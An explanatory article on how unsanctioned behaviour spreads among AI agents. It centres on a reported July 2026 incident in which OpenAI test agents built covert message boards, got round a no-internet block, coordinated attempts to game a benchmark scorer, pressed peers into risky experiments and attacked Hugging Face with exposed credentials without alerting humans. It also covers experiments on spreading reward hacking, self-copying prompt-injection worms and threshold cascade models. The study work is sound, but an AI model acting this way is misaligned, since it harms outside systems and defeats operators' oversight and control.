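# Cascading recruitment of AI agents into coordinated unsanctioned behaviour

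## What recruitment and cascades mean among AI agents

In cascading recruitment, a few members of a population start doing something, others join because of them, and each newcomer makes others more likely to join. Social scientists have long studied this process among people, and it became relevant to artificial intelligence once companies began running thousands of AI agents that could read one another's messages. In July 2026, about 700 agents run by the AI company OpenAI joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). However, many agents can do the same forbidden thing without a cascade, since each may have its own reasons.

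### Agents, copies and sandboxes

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions towards a task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into three steps: planning how to make progress, acting with the available tools, and observing the outcome. The model does the planning. A surrounding program, the harness, turns the model's output into actions, such as running a command or writing a file, and feeds the results back as text. The paper uses words like "plan" and "collude" for patterns of behaviour, without implying anything like human intent, and "join" and "recruit" are best read the same way.

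Many agents can run on the same model at once. These agents are called copies, and each has a task and its own record of what it has seen. Copies start out nearly alike and diverge as their records fill with different tasks, tool results and messages. For the July tests, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, on more than one model and with different limits on how long each could work. Some had the same task, and Wijk and colleagues found such agents seeking out their "exact duplicates" to work with.

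Current models usually write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. Investigators can often read this text, while other agents normally see only what the agent posts or saves. Written reasoning can omit the real causes of a model's behaviour, as Vaid notes in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), so if an agent writes "peers doing it", that is evidence but not proof that its peers influenced it.

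Operators try to contain this behaviour by running agents in sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out a model's actions, with limits on what code can run and whether it can affect the outside world. OpenAI also cuts off internet access for some tasks, and it intends agents to stay isolated from one another in most training and testing.

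### How agents come to read one another's output

Operators sometimes give agents a way to learn what other agents are doing. In a fraction of its runs, OpenAI turns on features that let an agent delegate work to other agents and exchange messages with them. A shared file is a simpler method. In Vaid's experiments, agents on a programming team could open a file that listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted or rejected. Every agent that opens such a file learns what the others did and how it turned out, even though the agents don't address each other.

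Agents have also found channels that nobody planned. A message board here means any shared place where agents can leave text that other agents read, whatever its original purpose. According to OpenAI, its agents' boards often began when one agent left a note for itself in an outside system, and other agents found the note and realised they could use the same place to communicate. The company dates the first entry on one board to 12 May 2026. An agent in a training run used a package manager, the service from which sandboxes fetch software, to leave a note asking for a missing file, though it judged in its reasoning that a reply was unlikely.

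A second board turned up on the public web. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, many of them on a small German wiki. Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) dates the first link dumps on that wiki to 24 May and counts roughly 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June. The tasks seem to have had a time limit, and the agents were leaving each other answers. Reuters then found more than ten other websites used in a similar way, according to a report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026).

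### Seeds, recruits and cascades

Unsanctioned behaviour is any action outside what an agent's operators allowed, whether or not they told the agent so in words. In Vaid's experiments, the instructions explicitly forbade the cheat. On the wiki, the prohibition was a technical block on writing to the internet, which the agents got around. Unsanctioned behaviour need not be harmful. Giving another agent an answer, for example, is unsanctioned if the operator did not permit it and ordinary teamwork otherwise.

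Recruitment occurs when an agent joins an activity because of what other agents said or did, and would not have joined otherwise. A seed is an agent that starts the behaviour without being recruited. A cascade is a chain of recruitment in which each new participant makes others more likely to join.

The definition doesn't specify how much influence it takes to recruit another agent. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) describes models ranging from those in which a single contact can be enough, as with a disease, to those in which an agent joins only when the combined pressure from already active agents exceeds its own threshold. Both kinds of chain fit the definition. Vaid produced such a chain in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. In networks where the honest agents posted no warnings,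 cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, spreading well beyond the planted agent's six neighbours.

### The counterfactual test

Nobody can observe whether a single agent would have joined without seeing the others, because it either saw them or did not. But an experimenter can run many copies of the agent, some that see the others and some that don't, and compare how often they join.

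Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the test. Among agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 44% cheated when the team's record contained no accepted cheat, and 96% cheated when it contained one. For the older gpt-4.1, the rates were 9% and 86%.

The gap between the two figures measures recruitment. Of every hundred gpt-5.6-luna agents, 96 cheated after seeing the example, but about 44 would have cheated anyway. So the example recruited about 52, or as many as 56 if it also deterred a few agents from cheating. No one can tell which agents were recruited.

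*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) had a cleaner baseline. In its experiment, a peer openly asked an agent, for up to 20 rounds, to reveal a secret that the agent's operator had told it never to share. Agents on the open model Qwen3-32B revealed the secret in 66 of 152 development episodes. They never did so when the peer asked only for ordinary task details or when no peer was present, so the peer's request for the secret accounts for every breach.

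The phrase "had it not seen the others" is ambiguous. It could mean that the agent never saw the peer's message, or that it saw the same content without being told it came from a peer. When Vaid showed agents a cheat as a teammate's work, 84 of 84 copied it; when the identical cheat appeared as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 did. Most of the effect therefore came from seeing working code. The definition of recruitment uses the first, broader reading, so an agent that picks up a method from a peer and uses it counts as a recruit, even if reading the same code in a manual would have had nearly the same effect.

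One result doesn't fit the scheme neatly. Of the agents that saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, while none of the agents that saw an empty record did. The teammates clearly influenced the agents that cheated, but these agents are better classed as seeds because there was no cheating yet for them to join.

Outside a laboratory there is no second run to compare with, and proving from the records of a real incident that one agent influenced another is a hard statistical problem, especially when the agents are copies of one model.

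### Common causes, orders and hijacking

A common cause is a shared circumstance, such as the same model or task, that makes agents act alike without influencing one another. In Vaid's teams, 133 of 408 agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty and they had no one to copy. Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. The difference came from one sentence that appeared only in the teams' instructions, which said that any code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who weren't given the sentence.

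Independent invention and copying can both produce the same act within a day. On the July message board, two agents set up personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and Wijk and colleagues believe the second thought of it independently. Another agent clearly copied hours later, when it inspected an existing mailbox, reasoned that it would use the new convention, and made one for itself.

The counterfactual test rules out only cases where agents act alike because of a common cause. An agent that obeys its operator, or one hijacked by malicious text, also would not have acted without the message, so excluding these cases from recruitment requires separate grounds.

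An agent follows an order because the sender has authority over it. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, assigns this authority by role. When one copy of Claude orchestrates others, it acts as their operator or user. It treats what those subagents send back as information rather than orders. Claude treats instructions embedded in documents or tool results the same way, and it need not follow instructions from agents that have no such role. Work that an operator has ordered is sanctioned by definition, however many agents take part.

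Hijacking differs in that what spreads is the text of an attack. In a prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it, worded so that the model treats it as a command. A self-copying prompt also makes the agent reproduce the text in its output, where the next agent reads it. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits an earlier demonstration, Morris II, with showing that such prompts can spread through AI applications like a computer worm. *Prompt Infection* (2024) extended the idea to agents that talk to each other directly and found that self-copying attacks outperformed non-copying ones in most scenarios.

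A hijacked agent can pass on malicious instructions without knowing what other agents have done, and the number that have acted makes no difference to it. In recruitment, by contrast, a behaviour spreads along with news of how it turned out, and each recruit carries out the behaviour in its own way. In Vaid's first experiment, for example, every agent that cheated wrote original code. A filter that recognises a malicious string may stop a worm, but recruits may have no string in common.

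### Four invented cases

Suppose an operator gives the same impossible programming task to a hundred copies of one model, each in its own sandbox with no way to communicate with the others, and forty of them cheat. Each copy would have behaved the same way without the other ninety-nine, so the cheating has a common cause. All forty are seeds, none are recruits, and there is no cascade. An operator who looked only at the total could easily suspect coordination.

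Next, suppose a hundred agents work under a coordinator that the operator has put in charge. The coordinator tells them to move the company's files to a new server at midnight, and they all do. None would have acted without another agent's message, but the behaviour is sanctioned because the operator allowed the work. If the coordinator then exceeds its brief and tells them to take a competitor's files as well, the behaviour is unsanctioned, because the coordinator can't pass on permission it doesn't have. The coordinator is then a seed and the hundred agents are its recruits, even though the second order looks the same to them as the first. There is still no cascade, because they are all responding to the coordinator and no agent's compliance affects another's.

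In the third case, an outsider hides text in a shared document. Any agent that reads it sends its files to a stranger and pastes the text into the next document it edits. By evening, a hundred agents have done so. The spread has the structure of a cascade, since each infected agent makes further infections more likely. But it involves no recruitment, because the agents carried out and passed on an outsider's command rather than responding to each other's conduct.

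Suppose an agent reports on a message board that it got past a test by a forbidden route. Five agents stuck on the same test try the route and report that it works. Twenty more, which had ignored the first report, use the route after seeing six, and their reports bring in another sixty. This is a cascade because it has a seed, it has recruits that would otherwise have failed the test or reported it, and each reported success adds to what the next reader sees. If the first five recruits had used the route without posting, later readers would have seen only the original message. The board might still have recruited a hundred agents, as an advertisement could, but none of them would have helped recruit the others.

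### When a peer's message reads like an instruction

Real messages are seldom as tidy as these, partly because everything reaches a language model as text. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) makes the strong claim that instructions and data are "fundamentally indistinguishable" to agents, because agents process both as tokens, the fragments of text a model reads. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives a finer account, in which each message has a privilege level that depends on its source and contains both an instruction component and a data component. The same words can be a plain report in one context and imply a directive in another. A post that an agent fetches from a board with a tool should have low privilege and be treated as data, but the model may not treat it that way.

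One of the July agents paused after reasoning that running code on Hugging Face's systems was outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent's next thought, quoted by OpenAI, was "GO authorization arrived!", and it carried on. This is recruitment by the definitions above, because the sender had no authority to approve the action, even though the recipient treated its message as an order. Training may have encouraged the mistake. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which could explain why they acted on peers' requests, but the investigation did not examine this.

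*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested the effects of precedent and authority separately. Agents faced an impossible software repair and a test file they were not allowed to edit. Some learned that a peer had edited the file without penalty, while others received a forged message authorising the edit. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never edited the file after hearing about the peer, but did so in 2 of 7 runs after the forged permission when it had a full set of tools. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 never edited it under either condition. With at most seven runs per condition, this is weak evidence, and the OpenAI models that Vaid tested readily followed a peer's example. Still, the results suggest that some models that don't follow a peer's example will act on apparent permission, and any agent can post either kind of message on an improvised board.

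The distinction between recruitment and hijacking is not always clear either. Some July agents had the job of finding others to run risky experiments, so the appeal they acted on included a request to recruit. Such an appeal resembles a self-copying prompt, except that the recruiter chose whom to approach and argued the case in its own words, and the agents it approached sometimes hesitated or tried to put it off.

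## How about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face

The July attack grew out of a test that many agents had no legitimate way to pass. In ExploitGym, a public benchmark of hacking skill, an agent is given software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called the flag. A program called the scorer then checks whether the agent has passed. None of the tasks called for an attack on Hugging Face.

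About 1,200 agents came to use a message board that OpenAI had never provided, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. Most of the evidence on who joined, when and why comes from Wijk and colleagues. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, with access to the records of about 1,300 agents. OpenAI published its own summary and a longer technical report on the same day, 26 August.

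### Unsolvable tasks and long budgets

The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. They did not plan this, but it is often hard to tell in advance whether a flaw is usable. OpenAI found in its own results that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks were 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

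An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, but a stuck agent can keep trying until it uses up its budget, the amount of computation its operator allows. Some of the July budgets lasted for days. OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning effort were more likely to use the board. A long run gives an agent more time both to come across a board and to run out of permitted ideas, and OpenAI's figures don't separate the two effects.

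The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they shared a package repository run by OpenAI, which showed traces of what other agents had fetched. A stuck agent searching the repository could therefore work out that others were running at the same time, before any of them had posted a message.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration between agents, among other things. The split depends partly on how many agents OpenAI launched on each model, so it doesn't show which model's agents joined more readily.

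These agents also worked under looser conditions than the agents OpenAI's customers use. After the incident, OpenAI found that the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. The number of agents that joined in July is therefore a poor guide to how agents would behave in OpenAI's products.

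### The board that OpenAI erased

The message board that began with the note of 12 May was in this repository, and agents used it for weeks before the July tests. OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the repository, so they didn't have to break in. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the repository as a message board, and on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not understand at the time that the board existed or why it mattered.

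On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents brought the repository down. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day and switched to a fresh copy of the repository on 6 July. As a side effect, the switch erased every message on the board. Testing resumed on 7 July.

Erasing the messages did not change the research model, which had trained during the weeks when the old board was in use. OpenAI later searched the reasoning text from one of the training runs behind the model and found that unauthorised communication stayed roughly level overall, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI thinks the habit began as a spillover from training with its official collaboration tool, and that further training reinforced it.

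By 17:00 UTC on 8 July, about 20 hours after the first of the new agents started, some of them were leaving each other messages again. No old messages had survived for them to read, so their shared training is a more likely explanation for the restart than recruitment.

### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

The board that agents used on the afternoon of 8 July stayed small. About five hours later, an agent that didn't know about that board started another, which grew. This agent, which named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, had discovered that it could leave short texts in the repository and at first looked for a way to use this to cheat. About seven hours after the discovery, it had concluded that its task was impossible and had noticed traces of other agents, and it posted a request for ideas.

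An outsider would barely understand the request, but Wijk and colleagues found that agents often understood such terse messages immediately, perhaps because they ran on the same or similar models and had similar tasks. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

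PHASEONE10841 was a seed by any definition, yet it reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment by coincidence. Its own post had apparently set off the messaging.

Growth was uneven. In the second three hours 23 agents joined, fewer than half as many as in the first three. The large increases came later, as OpenAI launched further batches of agents on 10 and 11 July, so the total of 1,200 reflects the supply of new agents as well as the board's ability to attract them. That total is well under a tenth of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched. The investigators can't say what the rest did when they got stuck, because OpenAI selected the records by searching for agents that had interacted with the board. Coverage within that group is good. The investigators traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their records, though some of these matches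 were only likely.

Questions and requests were common on the first evening, but over time answers and ideas outnumbered them by about two to one. Within an hour of the board's start, an agent suggested a way to work out the flag for any task without exploiting anything. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had a working version within four hours.

They could have submitted those flags and passed. But some agents had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would also check each agent's record and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's scorer made no such check. This mistake spread on the board along with the useful information. When a newcomer asked PHASEONE10841 for its notes, the newcomer learned that the agents had a method for producing flags and that the scorer would supposedly reject the result. Agents that had already seen their own flag called themselves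 "poisoned" because they expected the scorer to disqualify them. For the next four days, hundreds of agents looked for ways to make their cheating look legitimate.

### The coordinator and the recruiters

The newcomer that asked for those notes had arrived about ten hours after the board began. It had the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget, so PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer could take over the research. The newcomer became the board's main coordinator. It complained in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and divided the work into projects. It sent hundreds of assignments to specific agents, which often passed parts of them on.

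Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that originated with this coordinator, either directly or through other agents. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. The coordinator sent about a fifth of all assignments on 9 July but only about a twentieth by 11 July, when other agents had taken over much of the organising.

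Some projects needed agents to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. In one, an agent about to submit its answer arranged for the board to receive information about the scorer afterwards. The agent could fail its task if the arrangement malfunctioned, and only others would benefit if it worked, because the agent would have stopped running by then. After an agent called 49903 proposed the idea on 9 July, a flurry of agents near the end of their budgets tried it. Agent 49903 also set up the arrangement, but removed it minutes before submitting its answer because it judged the risk too high for the likely gain.

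The first wave of these experiments then died out. The experiments resumed only because the coordinator made them a priority and appointed agents to run them. These agents looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to take part. The volunteers they recruited on 10 July seem to have got no results. Early on 11 July one more volunteer, with technical help from about half a dozen others, sent back part of the information the recruiters wanted.

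Recruiters sometimes applied heavy pressure. One agent agreed to a risky experiment after reasoning, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." It later tried to postpone the experiment for two hours. Another agent replied that the first agent was poisoned anyway and had nothing to lose, while the result could save hundreds of others, and asked it to "please honor commit". The first agent weighed its remaining budget against fairness to the group and decided to go ahead. The investigators did not confirm that it ran the experiment.

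One agent gave way even though it had a very large part of its budget left. It worried about forfeiting its chance, but other agents told it to go ahead. It concluded that its own prospects might already be close to zero: "Sacrifice rational." Because it was poisoned, it saw little value in the budget it was giving up. Had it known that the scorer did not check how agents obtained their flags, the same reasoning would have led it to refuse.

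Agents also shared bad results on the board. On 9 July an agent volunteered to try to force a reset of its own machine, announced the test, and never reported back. Within ten minutes others were posting warnings not to repeat it, and agents became much more cautious about forcing resets. That evening, several volunteers in a different experiment stopped posting at about the same time, and another agent told the rest to stop the experiment. The investigators counted seven agents that had ended their runs in the five minutes before this warning, the most in any five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours.

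These cases show that recruitment under pressure happened, but not how often it worked. AI agents selected most of the examples from a huge body of text, and the investigators don't say how many agents the recruiters failed to persuade.

### How the attack drew in the board

Agents hoped that records of earlier test runs stored on Hugging Face would reveal how the scorer worked. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 identified a restricted dataset and asked on the board whether anyone had access. A day later an agent called 38148c took up the search, found working credentials that their owners had exposed on the internet, and posted them. For the rest of 10 July some agents requested access to private datasets or tried to open accounts, with little success.

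At about 04:40 on 11 July, agent 38148c found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose data it should have kept private. A second agent posted its own reproduction of the result on the board. A third, MARB051, then dropped its own project, posted an alert and set up a place on the board to organise the work.

After that, the share of agents on the board that had been involved in some way rose from about 20% to over 90%. The increase was steep from 06:00, more agents joined between 08:00 and 09:00 than in any other hour, and hundreds more switched to the attack around noon. The investigators estimated these times from clues in the records. Most of the estimates appear accurate to within minutes, but a few could be off by hours.

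The investigators counted preparatory steps such as searching for exposed credentials as participation, so the agents in the starting 20% had not necessarily broken into anything. Some of the agents they counted may have taken part only briefly. The figure of over 90% refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. That gives at least 480 participants, so roughly 200 of the 700 must have come from outside this group. Agents that first found the board during the attack joined in very quickly.

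The post that preceded the rise showed that the method worked and gave every reader the means to use it. Joining became more promising and much easier within the same hour, so the participation curve cannot show which change mattered more, or whether the growing number of participants also had an effect.

Around 16:00 an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. It and another agent, LILY, began assigning other agents to separate parts of the attack, which the agents called lanes. By that afternoon about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned Hugging Face.

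Agents were surprisingly deferential to these organisers. When JAN183411 asked the others to hold off while it prepared its next step, OpenAI found agents reasoning that they needed to respect the hold and ask permission. But agents did not always comply with such requests, and one complained on the board that another had ignored its requests to pause. According to OpenAI, agents eventually ran commands on 41 Hugging Face production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

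### The reasons that joiners wrote down

To find out why agents took part, Wijk and colleagues had AI agents go through the records of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour. A participant could have several reasons.

| Reason found in the agent's record | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
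| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| A direct assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent's task was about | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group, or returning a favour | 21 |

On average, each agent that joined had between three and four of these reasons. When the AI agents had to pick each joiner's main reason, they chose learning about the scorer for about 60% of joiners and finding solutions or earlier records for about 30%. OpenAI's summary puts more weight on the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because an agent could want the records of earlier attempts for either purpose, and the investigators thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

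Three-quarters of the agents that joined had no recorded assignment, so orders from coordinators can't explain most of the rise. Helping peers comes last in the table, yet many agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. The investigators noticed no agents that used others' work without contributing.

None of the table's seven categories covers joining because others had joined, so the table doesn't show how common that reason was. It does appear elsewhere in the records. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems went beyond its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

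Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help them. JAN183411 reasoned that even records of failed attempts might contain something new, and that it had budget to spare for helping the wider group. The main coordinator hoped Hugging Face's systems were somehow connected to the programs in the tests, though it recognised this was unlikely. It seemed to lose interest when the agents it had assigned found no connection.

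The table is only a rough guide, because GPT-5.6 Sol did the classifying and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. About 5% of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them, although they noticed no instance of this. They couldn't have classified the records by hand in six days, because most ran to many millions of tokens.

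The choice of hour also matters, because an agent that joined between 8 and 9 in the morning could already read about a method that worked. The agents that had looked for credentials a day earlier could not, and may have acted for different reasons.

### Refusals and a veto

Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Recognising this rarely stopped them. The investigators describe one agent that refused altogether, after concluding that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious. A second realised it could shut down or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to for ethical reasons, but kept using stolen credentials.

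OpenAI quotes further refusals. One agent that saw others taking control of Hugging Face servers called this "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." OpenAI doesn't say how many agents declined. Of the 533 established users of the board, at most 53 stayed out of the attack, and some of those may have been busy with something else.

A reader of the board would have found many reports from participants and few from agents that had refused, because other agents can't see a refusal that stays in private reasoning. At least one agent posted that it was declining because it considered the attack off-task and unethical. OpenAI reports that some agents took destructive action to stop transfers of private data. No agent in the investigators' records alerted a human.

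Objections to a particular tactic could succeed. One agent had found a way to send email from a system the agents had broken into, and it considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It worried that this might count as social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), so it asked the board for consent or a veto. Another agent vetoed the plan, and the first one obeyed. The veto came under the handle 38148c, the same name as the agent that had found the credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

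This veto worked because the proposer asked first and waited for a reply. In another case, an agent announced a riskier step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. Nobody objected, and the agent went ahead.

### How the activity ended

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment. The eleven agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had rated as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped running by early that day. Wijk and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suspect that an outside process killed the runs, since the agents had not been discussing a shared deadline. The attack had also produced little that was useful for deceiving the scorer, and activity fell sharply.

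Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents on 13 July. Some thought the loss of access was a technical fault and decided to wait until the service recovered. One posted on the board that its credential no longer worked and that its lane was dead. Others turned back to OpenAI's own systems.

Agents continued to use the board after the attack. Anyone could post under any name, and one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action. After that, on 13 July, some agents began signing messages cryptographically so that others could check who had given a go-ahead. By the end of that day, 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages. A later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the earlier agents' practice of signing messages.

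On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access. A security alert that day led OpenAI to the activity, and the company began stopping the ExploitGym runs. Early on 20 July, its responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Later that day, OpenAI connected the activity to the break-in that Hugging Face had disclosed on 16 July.

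### Other message boards

The July board was one of several channels agents used to communicate. OpenAI's records include a two-way exchange between agents on a second copy of the package repository on 17 June. During the attack, some agents passed files to each other through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the repository between 7 and 13 July.

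Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models involved had tended to build such boards since at least May, when agents also began using the German wiki. The investigators note that improvised boards have also appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. They link to an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during cyber tests.

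Agents that start a board therefore do not seem especially rare, though boards that attract more than a thousand agents may be. The two boards of 8 July began about five hours apart in the same repository, among agents working on the same benchmark, but only one grew large. Wijk and colleagues report this difference but do not explain it.

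## Threshold models: how a few participants can tip many

Two crowds that look alike can behave very differently, as the two message boards of 8 July did. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) traced the difference to how many others each person needs to see join before joining too.

### A crowd of one hundred

Granovetter's main example is a riot. The risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, so whether joining is worthwhile depends partly on how many others have joined. A person's threshold is the number, or share, of others who must have joined before that person does. Someone with a threshold of zero would riot alone, and so can seed a larger riot.

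The same arithmetic applies to 100 AI agents that can all see how many others have taken a forbidden shortcut. Suppose one agent has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The agent with threshold 0 takes the shortcut unprompted. The agent with threshold 1 sees one participant and joins, then the agent with threshold 2 sees two and joins, and this continues until all 100 have taken the shortcut.

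If one agent's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the seed still acts, but every other agent needs to see at least two participants and can see only one. The cascade stops at one agent, though the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51.

Groups with the same average threshold can have different outcomes. In *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades*, Piper Harris and Chad Topaz compare two groups of ten people with an average threshold of 4.5. If each person has a different threshold from 0 to 9, all ten join. If five have a threshold of 0 and five have a threshold of 9, the cascade stops at five, because each of the remaining five would join only after nine others had.

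Granovetter found a similar jump with a more realistic, bell-shaped distribution. He kept the average threshold of 100 people at 25 and varied the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds spread around the average. As the spread grew, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. With a wider spread, more people have very low thresholds and can start the chain.

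Inferring people's dispositions from the size of a crowd is therefore risky. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't think stealing was right but would have lost status by holding back once others had joined in. Likewise, the near-universal participation on the July board doesn't show that most of its users would have attacked anyone if the others had stayed out.

Whether a crowd riots also depends on who happens to be in it. Granovetter imagined crowds of 100 gathering at random in a city where thresholds run evenly from 0% to 99%. About 37% of these crowds would contain nobody with a threshold of zero, so no riot would start. Another 14% or so would contain one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1%. About half the crowds would therefore end with one rioter or none, while others from the same city could riot in full. Similarly, when an operator launches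 agents in batches, one batch without a cascade is weak evidence that the next won't have one. If each batch independently had a 10% chance of a large cascade, the chance of at least one cascade across ten batches would be 65%.

The model is of little use when people don't respond to one another. Granovetter takes an example from the sociologist Max Weber, in which people on a street open their umbrellas as a shower begins. The rain is a common cause, and most people would open an umbrella even on an empty street, so nearly everyone has a threshold of zero.

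Granovetter adapted the idea of a threshold from the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, studied how individual choices about where to live can separate two groups, and found that the outcome does not simply match what individuals want. His thresholds were for leaving a neighbourhood. Easterly (2009), in *The Tipping Point*, describes the chain reaction among white residents who differ in how many non-white neighbours they will accept. The least tolerant leave first, which lowers the white share and pushes the next least tolerant past their limit, until even fairly tolerant residents leave.

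### The population equation

For a large population it is easier to work with shares than with individuals. If 60% of a crowd has joined, the share taking part in the next round is the share of people whose threshold is 60% or lower. Harris and Topaz extend this rule to include seeds and the strength of social influence:

H(t+1) = p + (1 − p)F(aH(t))

Here H(t) is the share of agents taking part in round t, and p is the share that are seeds. The coupling strength, a, is the pressure on each agent when all the others take part, so the pressure is aH when a share H takes part. F(x) is the share of non-seed agents whose thresholds are x or lower. The participants in the next round are therefore the seeds plus every non-seed agent whose threshold is at or below the current pressure.

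Suppose the thresholds lie evenly between 0 and 1, so F(x) equals x up to a maximum of 1, and 2% of agents are seeds. With a coupling strength of 0.8, participation goes from 2% to 3.6%, then 4.8%, then 5.8%. Each gain is 78% as large as the one before, so participation levels off near 9%. With a coupling strength of 1.2, participation goes from 2% to 4.4%, then 7.1%, then 10.4%. Each gain is about 18% larger than the last, and everyone has joined by the fourteenth round.

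A level that the equation reproduces from one round to the next is called a fixed point. It is stable if participation returns to it after a small disturbance. In the first example 9% is a stable fixed point, and in the second the only fixed point is 100%. The same 2% of seeds has very different effects as the coupling strength approaches 1:

| Coupling strength | Final share taking part |
|---|---|
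| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 29% |
| 0.99 | 67% |
| 1.2 | 100% |

Harris and Topaz derive a general condition for when a tiny disturbance will grow. Let f(0+) be the density of thresholds just above zero, which measures how many agents are almost ready to join. If a·f(0+) is greater than 1, even a very small group of seeds can set off growth. If the product is less than 1, a small enough disturbance stays small.

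In a population of n agents, one new participant raises the pressure on everyone else by a/n. About n × f(0+) × a/n, or a·f(0+), agents have thresholds low enough to respond, so the condition holds when each early participant recruits more than one other. Epidemiologists use the same logic when they ask how many people one infected person will infect. In the example with evenly spread thresholds, the density is 1, so tipping depends only on whether the coupling strength exceeds 1.

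A population that passes this test can still be tipped by a large group of seeds. Suppose the coupling strength is 1 and all thresholds lie evenly between 0.2 and 0.3. No agent has a threshold near zero, so a·f(0+) is 0 and small disturbances recruit nobody. Seeds making up 20% of the population also recruit nobody, but 21% would recruit everyone within three rounds. The population can come to rest at low or high participation, depending on where it starts. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling's main finding from examples such as applause, jaywalking and bank runs was that several such resting points are possible.

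A population that fails the test can still settle well short of full participation. With the same coupling strength of 1.2, seeds making up 2% of agents and a density of 1 near zero, participation settles near 38% if the thresholds follow an exponential distribution, which has a long tail of very resistant agents. The tipping condition covers only the start of a cascade, and its final size also depends on the rest of the threshold distribution.

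### When a given number of seeds can recruit anyone

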